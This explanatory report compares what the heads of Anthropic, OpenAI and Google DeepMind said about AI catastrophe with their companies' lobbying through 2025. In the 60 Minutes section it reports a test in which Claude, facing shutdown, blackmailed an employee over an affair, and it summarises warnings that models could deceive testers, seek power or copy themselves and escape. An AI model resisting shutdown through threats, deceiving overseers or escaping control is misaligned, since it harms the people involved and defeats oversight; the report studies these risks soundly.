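# Frontier AI lab leaders' risk warnings and their companies' lobbying in 2025

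## What had the leaders of the three companies said before 2025?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Their chief executives, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, have all said publicly that the technology they build could end in catastrophe. The companies also lobby governments on AI, and in 2025 their requests differed noticeably, most of all on whether Congress should block state AI laws, on safety bills in California and New York, and on exports of AI chips. Judging whether the leaders' concern lasted, faded or gave way to business interests requires knowing what each of them had said before then.

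OpenAI began in San Francisco in 2015 and released ChatGPT in November 2022. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman said that a nonprofit fully controlled the company's for-profit arm, that investors' returns were legally capped, and that Microsoft had invested billions of dollars without getting a board seat. Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. TelecomLive's *Anthropic says California AI bill's benefits likely outweigh costs* lists Amazon and Alphabet among Anthropic's backers. Alphabet is Google's parent company, so Google has a financial interest in a competitor.

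Google DeepMind is a subsidiary of Google, which does the lobbying. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Because Google also has search, advertising and cloud businesses to protect, a Google letter about an AI bill is weaker evidence of Hassabis's views than an OpenAI letter is of Altman's.

In this report, catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to mass death or comparable harm because people misuse it (to make a biological weapon, for instance) or lose control of it. Licensing means that a developer needs the government's permission to build or release certain models. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Preemption became contentious for AI because Congress had passed no general AI safety law, so overriding state laws could leave nothing in their place. Export controls are government limits on foreign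 sales of advanced chips, chipmaking tools or model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model).

Public records show only part of a company's lobbying. In the United States, federal lobbying filings list how much a company spent and which bills or subjects it worked on, but the company need not disclose which side it took. Companies do state their positions in letters to legislators and sworn testimony. A private meeting leaves a record only if an official takes notes, and the public sees the notes only if someone obtains them. Companies also work through trade associations, which lobby for all their members and may take positions that a given member does not share.

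### The warnings of May 2023

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Altman said he would first set up an agency that would require a licence for any project beyond "a certain scale of capabilities" and could later revoke it. He would then set safety standards as specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Finally, he would require audits by independent experts.

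This was a strong position for a company to volunteer on its own regulation. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who also testified, wanted rules for particular uses of AI but not for the technology itself. The third witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, was closer to Altman. He wanted a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's. Kennedy also asked about money, and Altman said he had no equity in OpenAI.

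He attached a qualification, though, and it matters for everything that came later. When Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that anyone could design such a scheme, Altman told her that licensing was not meant for "what these models are capable of today". He wanted it for the approach to artificial general intelligence, which "may take a long time". On that view a company can favour licences for future systems and resist burdens on its current products without contradicting itself. It also means that the test of sincerity keeps moving into the future, until somebody decides that the dangerous systems have arrived. (By his next Senate testimony on AI, in May 2025, Altman was speaking against a requirement of government approval before release.)

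He was vaguer about the danger itself. *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023), an Associated Press report carried by The Christian Science Monitor, quoted him as saying that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He pointed to the United Nations' nuclear agency as a precedent for an international regulator. The report also quoted Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and former Biden official, who thought the fear of super-powerful systems was "very unfounded" and a distraction from existing harms such as discrimination and disinformation.

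Two weeks later, all three chief executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

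The statement is the closest thing to a common baseline, because Amodei, Altman and Hassabis endorsed the same words at the same time. But it contains no probability, date or policy, so a signatory could later support or oppose almost any bill without contradicting it.

Amodei and Altman had been more specific elsewhere. In a 2023 interview, Amodei estimated a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". People in the field call such an estimate a p(doom), though they define it differently; Amodei's wording covers any civilisational disaster, not only extinction. Altman called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015, before OpenAI existed, when he had no AI product to promote or defend. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial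 Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes both statements. It calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and its quotations were chosen to support that case, but they are real. For Hassabis, his 2023 signature has to serve as the baseline.

### Lobbying on the European AI Act

While Altman was touring world capitals and calling for global regulation, Time magazine obtained documents from the European Commission about what OpenAI had been asking for in Brussels. The European Union was then drafting its AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and imposes legal duties of transparency, traceability and human oversight on those labeled "high risk". Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and said they were worried that general-purpose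 systems would be labeled high risk by default. In September 2022 the company followed up with a seven-page white paper. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote of the model that preceded ChatGPT, though it acknowledged that customers could use it in high-risk ways.

In the paper, OpenAI asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have put systems such as ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E 2 in the high-risk class if their output could pass for human work. It also asked for exemptions for some uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions, and for permission to update a model for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment. Google and Microsoft had similarly lobbied legislators, arguing that the heaviest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk purpose, not on the (often larger) companies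 that build the underlying general-purpose system.

The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 was close to what OpenAI wanted. It didn't treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Makers of "foundation models", meaning powerful systems trained on large quantities of data, got a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the advocacy group European Digital Rights, who read OpenAI's white paper for Time. It is hard to say how much OpenAI influenced the result, since much bigger companies were lobbying for similar changes.

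This is partial evidence that the warnings were insincere and that OpenAI told senators one thing and Brussels another. The white paper predates the Senate hearing by eight months, and most of the disputed provisions dealt with job descriptions, exam questions and the labelling of generated text, which have little to do with extinction. Altman's distinction between current and future models explains much of the difference, but not all of it. The company wanted strict rules for systems nobody had built yet and light ones for the systems it was selling. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now complained that OpenAI boasted of its safety practices but objected as soon as anyone proposed making them a legal minimum. In the same month that he asked senators for a licensing agency, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply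 with the Act, a threat he soon took back.

The record is less direct for the other two companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the developers' lobbying and listed the European effort under "Google DeepMind", though the arguments it describes are Google's. It found no public information about lobbying by Anthropic on the Act. This is only weak evidence of restraint, because Anthropic was a young company at the time and OpenAI's lobbying wasn't publicly known until a journalist filed freedom-of-information requests.

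### California's SB 1047

In 2024, the California Legislature passed State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which was aimed at catastrophic risk. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and to substantial modifications of them. The bill addressed "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; damage on the same scale from a model that acts with little human supervision and does what would be a crime if a person did it; and other harms of comparable gravity.

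The bill required a developer, before training such a model, to secure it against theft, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol and publish a redacted version. Before release, the developer would have to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill forbade release if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year. Developers would have 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General, and they could not punish employees who took concerns to the authorities. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training,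 and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the cost threshold, the maximum penalties would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

On paper, SB 1047 was milder than what Altman had proposed to the Senate the previous year. It included two of his three recommendations, independent audits and testing for dangerous capabilities, although developers would design and run the tests themselves. It left out the third, a licensing requirement, so developers would judge their own models and need nobody's permission to release them.

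OpenAI opposed the bill anyway. In a letter to Wiener of 21 August 2024, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of safe frontier models but argued that the federal government should pursue it. The chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that weapons risks were a matter of national security and that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. He said states could keep to narrower subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Wiener answered that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. Wiener was nearly right, because Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and the new state board that would oversee frontier models but objected only to California being in charge of them.

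OpenAI's preference for federal rules was consistent with Altman's testimony, in which he had asked for a national or international agency, but what the company wanted from Washington had changed. The letter supported three bills in Congress, which Kwon said would give the new US AI Safety Institute a basis in law, widen access to research computing and fund AI education. It was the company's main letter on the country's most prominent AI safety bill, and it didn't mention licensing, which had been Altman's first recommendation fifteen months earlier.

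Google opposed the bill too. It registered as "oppose unless amended", and it sent Wiener a letter of concern, as did Meta, according to ThePrint. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google warned that state oversight and mandatory evaluations before release could fragment regulation. Business associations went further than the two companies' letters. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it passed and called the bill's requirements "premature".

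Anthropic took a different line, though people have often described its position as warmer than it was. The company first sent a "support if amended" letter with a list of changes, and legislators adopted many of them but left out many others. On the same day as OpenAI's letter to Wiener, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill now stood "halfway between our suggested version and the original". It wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added in the next sentence that "we are not certain of this". The letter fell short of an endorsement, but it had some value as a signal because it reached the governor when the rest of the industry wanted him to hear that the bill was a mistake. Anthropic had also helped to soften the bill before speaking well of it. Wanting a workable law or wanting a lighter burden could each explain that, and the letter alone doesn't show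 which motive was stronger.

The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September and raised concerns about which models it covered, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted. Wiener introduced a lighter bill, SB 53, in 2025.

### The change of government in January 2025

In its letter against SB 1047, OpenAI pointed to federal action as the alternative, particularly President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which it called a "landmark". Among other things, that order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Three days later he signed his own order, which made American dominance in AI the goal and told officials to draw up an AI Action Plan. The White House then invited advice on the plan, and the companies' written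 responses of March 2025 are the first documents that allow a direct comparison of their requests to the new government.

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. Talk of catastrophe was now a political liability for any company with business in Washington, which it had not been in 2023. Leaving AI safety to the federal government also meant something different, because the administration that was building up oversight of frontier models in August 2024 had been replaced by one that was taking it down.

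## What dangers did Amodei, Altman and Hassabis describe in 2025?

Amodei and Hassabis both described their worries at the February 2025 Paris summit, where Vance played down AI safety. Governments had started this series of summits in Britain in 2023 with safety as the theme. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, leaders in Paris preferred to talk about speeding up AI progress, and the loss of human control was a topic for side events.

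### Amodei on models that nobody understands

In a statement that Anthropic published after the summit, Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". He expected AI systems to amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He warned that groups outside government could use such systems to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that the systems could do harm by acting on their own. He also expected great disruption to jobs. More than 16 companies had already promised to follow safety plans, and Amodei wanted governments to enforce the transparency of those plans. Such a rule, called a transparency standard, makes developers publish how they test for and reduce severe risks, but does not require approval before release.

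He explained the danger more fully in April in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay on his own website. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but a model such as Anthropic's Claude learns from data and stores what it learns as billions of numbers that people can't readily interpret. Amodei argued that training could therefore give a model an unintended tendency to deceive people or seek power. Testers might not detect this by watching the model's behaviour, because it could deceive them too. He compared this to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Not understanding how models work also makes misuse harder to prevent, because developers can put filters on a model but learn of a way around them only when somebody finds it.

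Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million "features", or patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, in one medium-sized model, though Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion. In another experiment, one team planted a flaw in a model and challenged other teams to find it. Several did, some of them using interpretability tools. Amodei would "bet strongly" that such methods could reliably diagnose advanced models within five to ten years, but he feared that the "country of geniuses" might arrive in one or two.

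To narrow that gap, he proposed more research, a transparency standard, and export controls on chips for China. He thought the controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to make the most powerful systems safer. He opposed a legal duty to run interpretability tests because the methods were too new for legislators to know what to require. In a footnote, he doubted that companies could slow down at all, even in democratic countries, and compared the attempt to stopping "a freight train with your toe".

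All of this suited Anthropic, which had worked on interpretability since its founding and already published a safety policy of the kind Amodei wanted the law to require. He wrote that the company would try to turn its interpretability research into a commercial advantage. A company that believed his argument would presumably do the same things, so the overlap between his argument and Anthropic's interests doesn't count against him, but it makes the essay weak evidence that he was sincere.

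The essay is better evidence of candour, because in it Amodei admitted a weakness in his own argument. In his February statement to governments, he had cited "significant evidence" that models can deceive their users even after seemingly innocuous training. In April he wrote that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world conditions, and that in the experiments, many of them Anthropic's, researchers had guided the models' training "in a somewhat artificial way". Both accounts may be accurate, but Amodei gave governments the stronger claim and included the caveat only in the essay and its footnotes.

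By August, Amodei was objecting to his reputation as a pessimist. Fortune (2025) reported that he traced his sense of urgency to his father's death from an illness in 2006. The cure rate for that illness rose from 50 to roughly 95 percent within three or four years. He saw AI as the only way to solve biological problems "beyond human scale".

Amodei gave his best-known estimate on 17 September, when Jim VandeHei of Axios asked for his p(doom) at a conference in Washington. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he answered, "I really hate that term," and then put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent.

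In November, Amodei told CBS's *60 Minutes*, "We're thinking about losing control of the model," according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. He also repeated his prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Anthropic's researchers described a test in which they gave Claude an email account at an invented company. The emails revealed that the company was about to shut Claude down and that the one employee who could prevent it was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic said that almost all the popular models it tested from other companies did the same, and that Claude stopped doing so after Anthropic made changes. The test didn't supply the evidence that Amodei had admitted in April was missing, because the researchers had designed it to leave the model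 few options.

Amodei told his interviewer, Anderson Cooper, that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making such decisions, and gave this as a reason for regulation. When Cooper asked who had elected him and Altman, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). Amodei responded to the charge that he exaggerates for business reasons by saying that people could already verify some of his warnings and that for others "it will depend on the future".

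### Altman's essays and his answers to questions

Altman wrote mostly about AI's benefits. In January Altman (2025) wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI", or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He argued that the best way to make AI safe is to release it gradually, to give society time to adapt. In February he warned of authoritarian governments using AI to control their populations through mass surveillance. He proposed giving individuals more access to AI, and accepted that this would involve "trade-offs" with safety.

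Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* on 10 June, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He thought humanity was close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that whole classes of jobs would disappear but people would adapt. For safety, he proposed that developers first solve the alignment problem by guaranteeing that AI systems act on what people really want over the long term. They would then make superintelligence cheap and widespread, so that no person, company or country held too much of it. His example of misaligned AI was the social media feed that keeps people scrolling. He did not mention weapons or extinction.

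The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, accused Altman of trying to convince readers that all would be well when "the default is for everything to be not fine". The complaint is fair about Altman's tone but less fair about his substance, because he put solving alignment before distributing superintelligence. Taken literally, that order means nobody should release superintelligence yet, since nobody has solved alignment.

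Altman was much blunter six weeks later, on 22 July, when he spoke with Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, at a conference on bank capital (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference*, 2025). Someone in the audience asked what kept him awake at night, and he described three scenarios. In the first, "the bad guy gets superintelligence first" (Digital Trends, *OpenAI CEO reveals what it is about AI that keeps him awake*). In the second, people lose control of an AI system. In the third, society comes to rely on AI that it cannot understand and goes wrong "without a drop of malevolence from anyone" (Lifeboat Foundation, *Sam Altman’s worst-case AI scenario may already be here*). He assured the audience that people were working to prevent the first two, but gave no such assurance about the third.

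He also told the bankers that AI had "fully defeated" most ways of checking a customer's identity other than passwords (Fortune, 2025). QuickHelp's *Three Fears Concerning AI*, an unsigned blog post and so a weak source, quotes him as complaining that "the world is not taking us seriously" about AI's biological and cyber capabilities. OpenAI was expanding in Washington at the time, and a Guardian reporter thought Altman was presenting the company as indispensable (*OpenAI CEO tells Federal Reserve confab that entire job categories will disappear*, 2025).

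Altman returned to unintended harm at the Progress Conference in October, where he was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover, according to the summary of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). A licensing agency like the one he proposed in 2023 would have trouble with this danger. It could test whether a model copies itself onto outside computers, but people could slowly hand over their judgement to AI without any single model failing a test.

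### OpenAI's November post

OpenAI published *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) on 6 November under the company's name, not Altman's, so it shows what OpenAI was willing to publish but is only indirect evidence of what he thought. OpenAI called the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic" and wrote that "no one should deploy superintelligent systems" without being able to align and control them. It also raised the possibility that "the whole field should slow development" to study such systems as they come closer to improving themselves. These warnings went further than anything Altman had written on his blog that year.

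The post's section on regulation describes two cases. In the first, AI is a "normal technology" like the printing press or the internet, and ordinary policy can handle it. OpenAI placed current systems in this case and wanted "minimal additional regulatory burdens" on most developers and almost all uses, with no "50-state patchwork". In the second, superintelligence arrives and society has to adapt faster than it ever has before. OpenAI wrote that people should "not expect typical regulation to be able to do much either" in this case. Companies would instead work closely with the executive branch and with agencies in several countries, particularly on bioterrorism and self-improving AI.

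OpenAI therefore did not call for new binding rules on frontier developers in either case. It considered present systems too ordinary to need such rules and thought the rules would not work on future systems because those would be too strange. OpenAI wrote that "accountability to public institutions" mattered most, but it did not say how to secure it. It also wanted the leading laboratories to agree on shared safety standards, and compared this to the creation of building codes and fire standards. The comparison does not fit a voluntary scheme well, because governments enforce building codes by law.

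OpenAI expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, and it already considered its systems most of the way to being an AI researcher. By that forecast, the systems Altman had wanted to license in 2023 were perhaps a few years away, yet OpenAI no longer had a specific rule to propose for them.

### Hassabis and his two risks

Throughout 2025, Hassabis warned that "bad actors", from individuals to hostile states, could use AI for harm, and that people could lose control of increasingly autonomous systems. At the Paris summit he added that a race between developers makes both risks harder to manage, as Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* reported. He wanted rules, "but it has to be international", because otherwise nations would compete to avoid them. "It seems to be very difficult for the world to do," he said, and pointed to climate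 change. The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's declaration.

Two months later, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) asked him for a worst case. Hassabis answered that a system built to find cures could find toxins instead. Perrigo then asked whether AI that seeks power and escapes human control was the default outcome or a remote possibility. "The risks are unknown," Hassabis said. He took the disagreement among eminent researchers to mean that nobody knew enough to quantify the risks. Control might be easier than the pessimists feared, but he still saw "significant risk" and wanted research done before the systems arrived. He thought AGI was five to ten years away and doubted that society was ready.

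Perrigo also asked Hassabis about the pledge he had obtained when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, that the military would never use DeepMind's technology. Google now sells DeepMind's AI to armed forces, including those of the United States and Israel. Hassabis denied that he had compromised and said the world had become more dangerous. The first risk he described therefore depends heavily on who counts as a bad actor, and Google's view of that had changed since the purchase.

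In June, Hassabis repeated both risks to WIRED. He wanted regulation to be "nimble" and international, and Windows Central's *Google's DeepMind CEO lists 2 AGI existential risks to society* quotes him as adding, "I don't think today's systems are posing any sort of existential risk." That month, a week after Amodei's prediction about white-collar jobs, he told CNN he was more concerned about misuse and control than about employment, according to the version in Egypt Independent. Within the company, his remedies were to test models for dangerous capabilities and release them gradually, according to a TIME profile.

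Like Altman in 2023, Hassabis attributed the gravest danger to systems that did not exist yet. Unlike Altman then, he asked only for international rules, which he said countries were unlikely to agree on. His position may have been sincere, but it put no pressure on American legislators over any of the bills then before them.

### What the probabilities measure

| Date (2025) | Speaker | Audience | Danger named | Probability | Remedy |
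|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Amodei | Governments, after the Paris summit | Weapons of mass destruction; AI acting on its own; job disruption | None given | Enforced transparency; outside measurement of risks |
| February | Hassabis | Axios | Bad actors; unsafe racing | None given | International rules |
| April | Amodei | Researchers and general readers | Deception and power-seeking; misuse | None given | Interpretability; transparency standard; chip export controls |
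| April | Hassabis | TIME | Bad actors; loss of control | "Unknown", but "significant risk" | Research; international standards |
| June | Altman | Readers of his blog | Misaligned AI; concentrated power; lost jobs | None given | Solve alignment, then spread access |
| June | Hassabis | WIRED | Bad actors; loss of control | None given | Nimble, international regulation |
| July | Altman | Bankers and regulators | Hostile use; loss of control; dependence on AI; fraud | None given | Better identity checks (for fraud) |
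| September | Amodei | Axios conference in Washington | AI going "really, really badly" | 25% | No chip sales to China |
| November | OpenAI | General readers | "Potentially catastrophic" superintelligence | None given | Shared laboratory standards; work with governments; light rules for current AI |
| November | Amodei | Television viewers | Misuse; loss of control; lost jobs | None given | "Responsible and thoughtful regulation" |
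| December | Hassabis | Axios | "Doom", undefined | "Non-zero" | — |

Only two of these answers resemble a p(doom), and they can't be compared. Axios explained the term as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei gave the chance of things going very badly, which could include much less severe outcomes. He also gave a 75 percent chance that things go "really, really well". His two figures add up to 100 percent, leaving no room for a mediocre result, so they reflect strong worry and hope more than a careful forecast.

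Hassabis told Axios in December that his p(doom) was "non-zero". That could mean any probability above zero, so it doesn't show that he was less worried than Amodei. It fits what he told TIME in April about risks nobody could yet quantify. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive and Hassabis's superior, had been more forthcoming. He said on a podcast that he was optimistic but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", according to Axios.

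Other people's estimates don't help rank the three men either. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) treats "doom" as a catch-all covering both criminals with AI weapons and systems that escape human control. In the same article, the estimate of 10 to 20 percent from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, is for extinction alone, so Amodei's 25 percent could easily imply a smaller chance of extinction than Hinton's.

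### Changes since 2023 and 2024

Amodei's fears hardly changed. His 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, already covered bioterrorism, cybersecurity and misaligned AI. His 25 percent estimate is at the top of the range he gave that year, but this doesn't show rising alarm, because the wording differed and, as Axios noted, he had used the figure before. His optimism wasn't new either. *Machines of Loving Grace*, his essay on how AI could improve the world, is dated October 2024 on his website.

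In 2025 Amodei asked for weaker rules than SB 1047, which Anthropic had cautiously favoured in 2024. He wanted governments to make companies disclose their precautions, not to forbid risky releases. But he didn't soften his warnings. In January 2026 he published a 38-page essay on the "real danger" of damage to civilisation, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Altman changed the most, mainly in what he proposed to do about the risks. In 2023 he wanted a licensing agency, but in November 2025 his company doubted that typical regulation would do much about superintelligence. By 2025 he was also describing two less dramatic dangers, dependence and accidental persuasion, alongside weapons and loss of control. His July answer shows that he still held the older fears. The mild tone of his blog isn't much evidence of a retreat either, because earlier posts were also mild, with one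 giving career advice in December 2023 and another announcing a product in May 2024.

Hassabis's position changed the least of the three. In November 2022, before ChatGPT's release, he told Perrigo that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", and that some of his colleagues did not realise they were "holding dangerous material". On Google DeepMind's own podcast in 2024, he called for nimble regulation and international cooperation. In 2025 he repeated that position almost word for word. It was easier for him to stay consistent than for Altman, because he had never proposed anything as specific as a licence.

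### Tone and audience

Altman was reassuring on his blog in June and alarming at the Federal Reserve in July. If the warnings were mainly a way of selling regulation, they should have been strongest in front of officials and weakest in front of customers. But Altman was also uneasy that same week on the comedian Theo Von's podcast, whose listeners have no say over AI regulation, saying that "no one knows what happens next" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity as ‘this weird emergent thing’*). A simpler explanation for the change in tone is that someone at the Federal Reserve asked him directly what frightened him, whereas nobody was questioning him when he wrote his blog.

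The interviewers' questions probably shaped what Amodei and Hassabis said too. VandeHei asked Amodei for his p(doom), and Amodei gave a number even though he dislikes the term. Perrigo had to ask Hassabis for a worst case more than once, and Hassabis still went no further than toxins. With a different interviewer, Hassabis might have sounded more frightening or Amodei calmer, even if their views were the same.

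Amodei adjusted his emphasis in October, when he listed Anthropic's points of agreement with the Trump administration in a statement the company published. They included Anthropic's praise for the AI Action Plan and a $200 million agreement with the Department of War. But at the Washington conference where he gave his 25 percent estimate, he also criticized the administration, saying that letting American companies sell chips to China could be its "single most disastrous national security decision", according to Axios (2025).

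## What national and international rules did each company ask for?

On 6 February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Science Foundation asked the public for advice on the AI Action Plan that Trump had ordered two weeks earlier. They set no questionnaire, so people could write about whatever policies they thought most urgent. More than 10,000 individuals and organisations replied. A company that expected its own technology to become dangerous could ask for safety rules, but it was also free to write about other subjects instead, such as electricity.

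All three companies wrote about electricity. Anthropic (2025) wanted the country to build 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. The companies also wrote to please the Trump administration. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google looked forward to a "golden era of opportunity". Lehane (2025), who signed OpenAI's submission as the company's vice president for global affairs, opened it with a quotation from Trump's executive order. The tone of these documents is therefore poor evidence of what anyone at the companies believed, and their specific requests are better evidence.

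### Testing in the Action Plan submissions

The companies agreed that the Commerce Department should know how to test advanced models. Its small AI Safety Institute already tested new models by agreement with their developers, but it was unclear whether the new administration would keep the institute. Anthropic asked the government to preserve it. OpenAI suggested "reimagining" it as a single "front door" for companies dealing with any federal agency concerned with AI. Google wanted the department and its standards agency, NIST, to develop voluntary tests for major risks and help a private testing industry grow.

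The companies disagreed about whether testing should be mandatory. Anthropic wrote that if there was evidence that AI systems posed critical national security risks, developers "should be required" to test for them. It wanted the government to build expertise first, because officials could not otherwise gather or judge the evidence. For this, it wanted a team of specialists, classified computers for the tests, and a testing protocol that NIST would write with the intelligence agencies and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security.

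As evidence, Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had made "concerning improvements" in helping with parts of biological weapons development, and that voluntary exercises with the American and British government institutes had confirmed this. It also reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had answered most of its questions about biological weapons, even when the malicious purpose was obvious. Anthropic repeated Amodei's forecast that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as late 2026 or 2027.

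On that timetable, the government would have had about two years to gain the expertise, weigh the evidence and pass a law. Anthropic did not say how much evidence would be enough or what should happen to a model that failed. Requiring companies to test their models is much weaker than requiring the models to pass, but this was the only conditional request for mandatory testing in the three companies' proposals on testing.

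Lehane proposed that the government work with developers "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". Companies that joined would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts, protection for information they shared, and relief from state rules on the security of frontier models. Companies that stayed out would face no penalty beyond missing these benefits. Elsewhere in the submission, Lehane included among OpenAI's principles the idea that developers should follow clear technical standards and be "held accountable when they don't", but his scheme gave no official the power to enforce those standards.

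Google played down the dangers of AI more than the other companies did. "For too long," it wrote, AI policymaking had "paid disproportionate attention to the risks" and had often ignored the downsides of misguided regulation. It wanted governments to regulate particular uses of AI through existing laws, and pointed out that autocorrect does not carry the same risks as software in an emergency room. Google left the complaint about risks out of its blog summary of the submission.

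Google treated the most capable models separately, so the complaint gives an incomplete picture of its position. It wrote that progress towards AGI called for "new efforts" by the federal government, which should identify capabilities that might threaten national security and work out safeguards with industry. These measures would also be voluntary. On liability, Google wrote that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". Misuse by bad actors was one of Hassabis's two main fears. Google argued that a developer often can't see what its customers do with a model, which is reasonable for a model that runs on somebody else's computers but less so for one that Google runs itself.

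In interviews, Hassabis also warned about losing control of AI, as did Amodei and Altman, but their companies' proposals on testing barely mentioned it. All three companies described tests for weapons and cyberattack risks. Anthropic addressed loss of control indirectly, by asking for a study of the security measures that might ensure "sufficient control" over models that act with great independence. The omission may have been tactical, because national security arguments were the most likely to persuade this administration. Even so, officials who read only the submissions would have learned little about a danger that all three chief executives called serious.

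In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Action Plan, published in July, told CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, but it did not make testing mandatory. Anthropic got the testing capacity it wanted, and OpenAI got something close to the single point of contact with the federal government that it had proposed.

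### What Altman told the Senate in May 2025

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, two years after he had asked senators for a licensing agency. In his written statement to the Commerce Committee, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), he wrote that AGI would not reach its full potential "unless it's safe", that OpenAI tested its models relentlessly, and that the good would outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude". He wanted more chips, data and energy, but requested no safety rule. He was also confident that AGI would arrive before Trump's term ended in January 2029. In 2023 he had wanted licences for the approach to AGI, and his forecast implied that this approach was now well under way.

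He used the word "disastrous" in answer to the chairman, Ted Cruz, according to the transcript that Hendrix's publication, Tech Policy Press, released the next day. Cruz asked how harmful it would be if America copied the European Union and created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said. An introduction to the transcript put this more broadly, as though he had rejected any requirement that developers vet their own systems before release. Cruz had not asked about that. He had asked about government permission, and had described it in terms that made it hard to defend. (His American example was SB 1047, which did not require anyone's permission.)

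Altman said that AI depends on computing power, algorithms and data, and that if rules cut American companies off from any of these, people would use better products from elsewhere. This explanation had little to do with approvals, but he was more specific later, when Senator Eric Schmitt asked what had gone wrong in Europe. He said OpenAI's staff had a running joke about announcing a great new feature that was "not available in the EU", because a model had to go through a long process there first. He expected Europeans to miss out on models that were "quite safe and robust".

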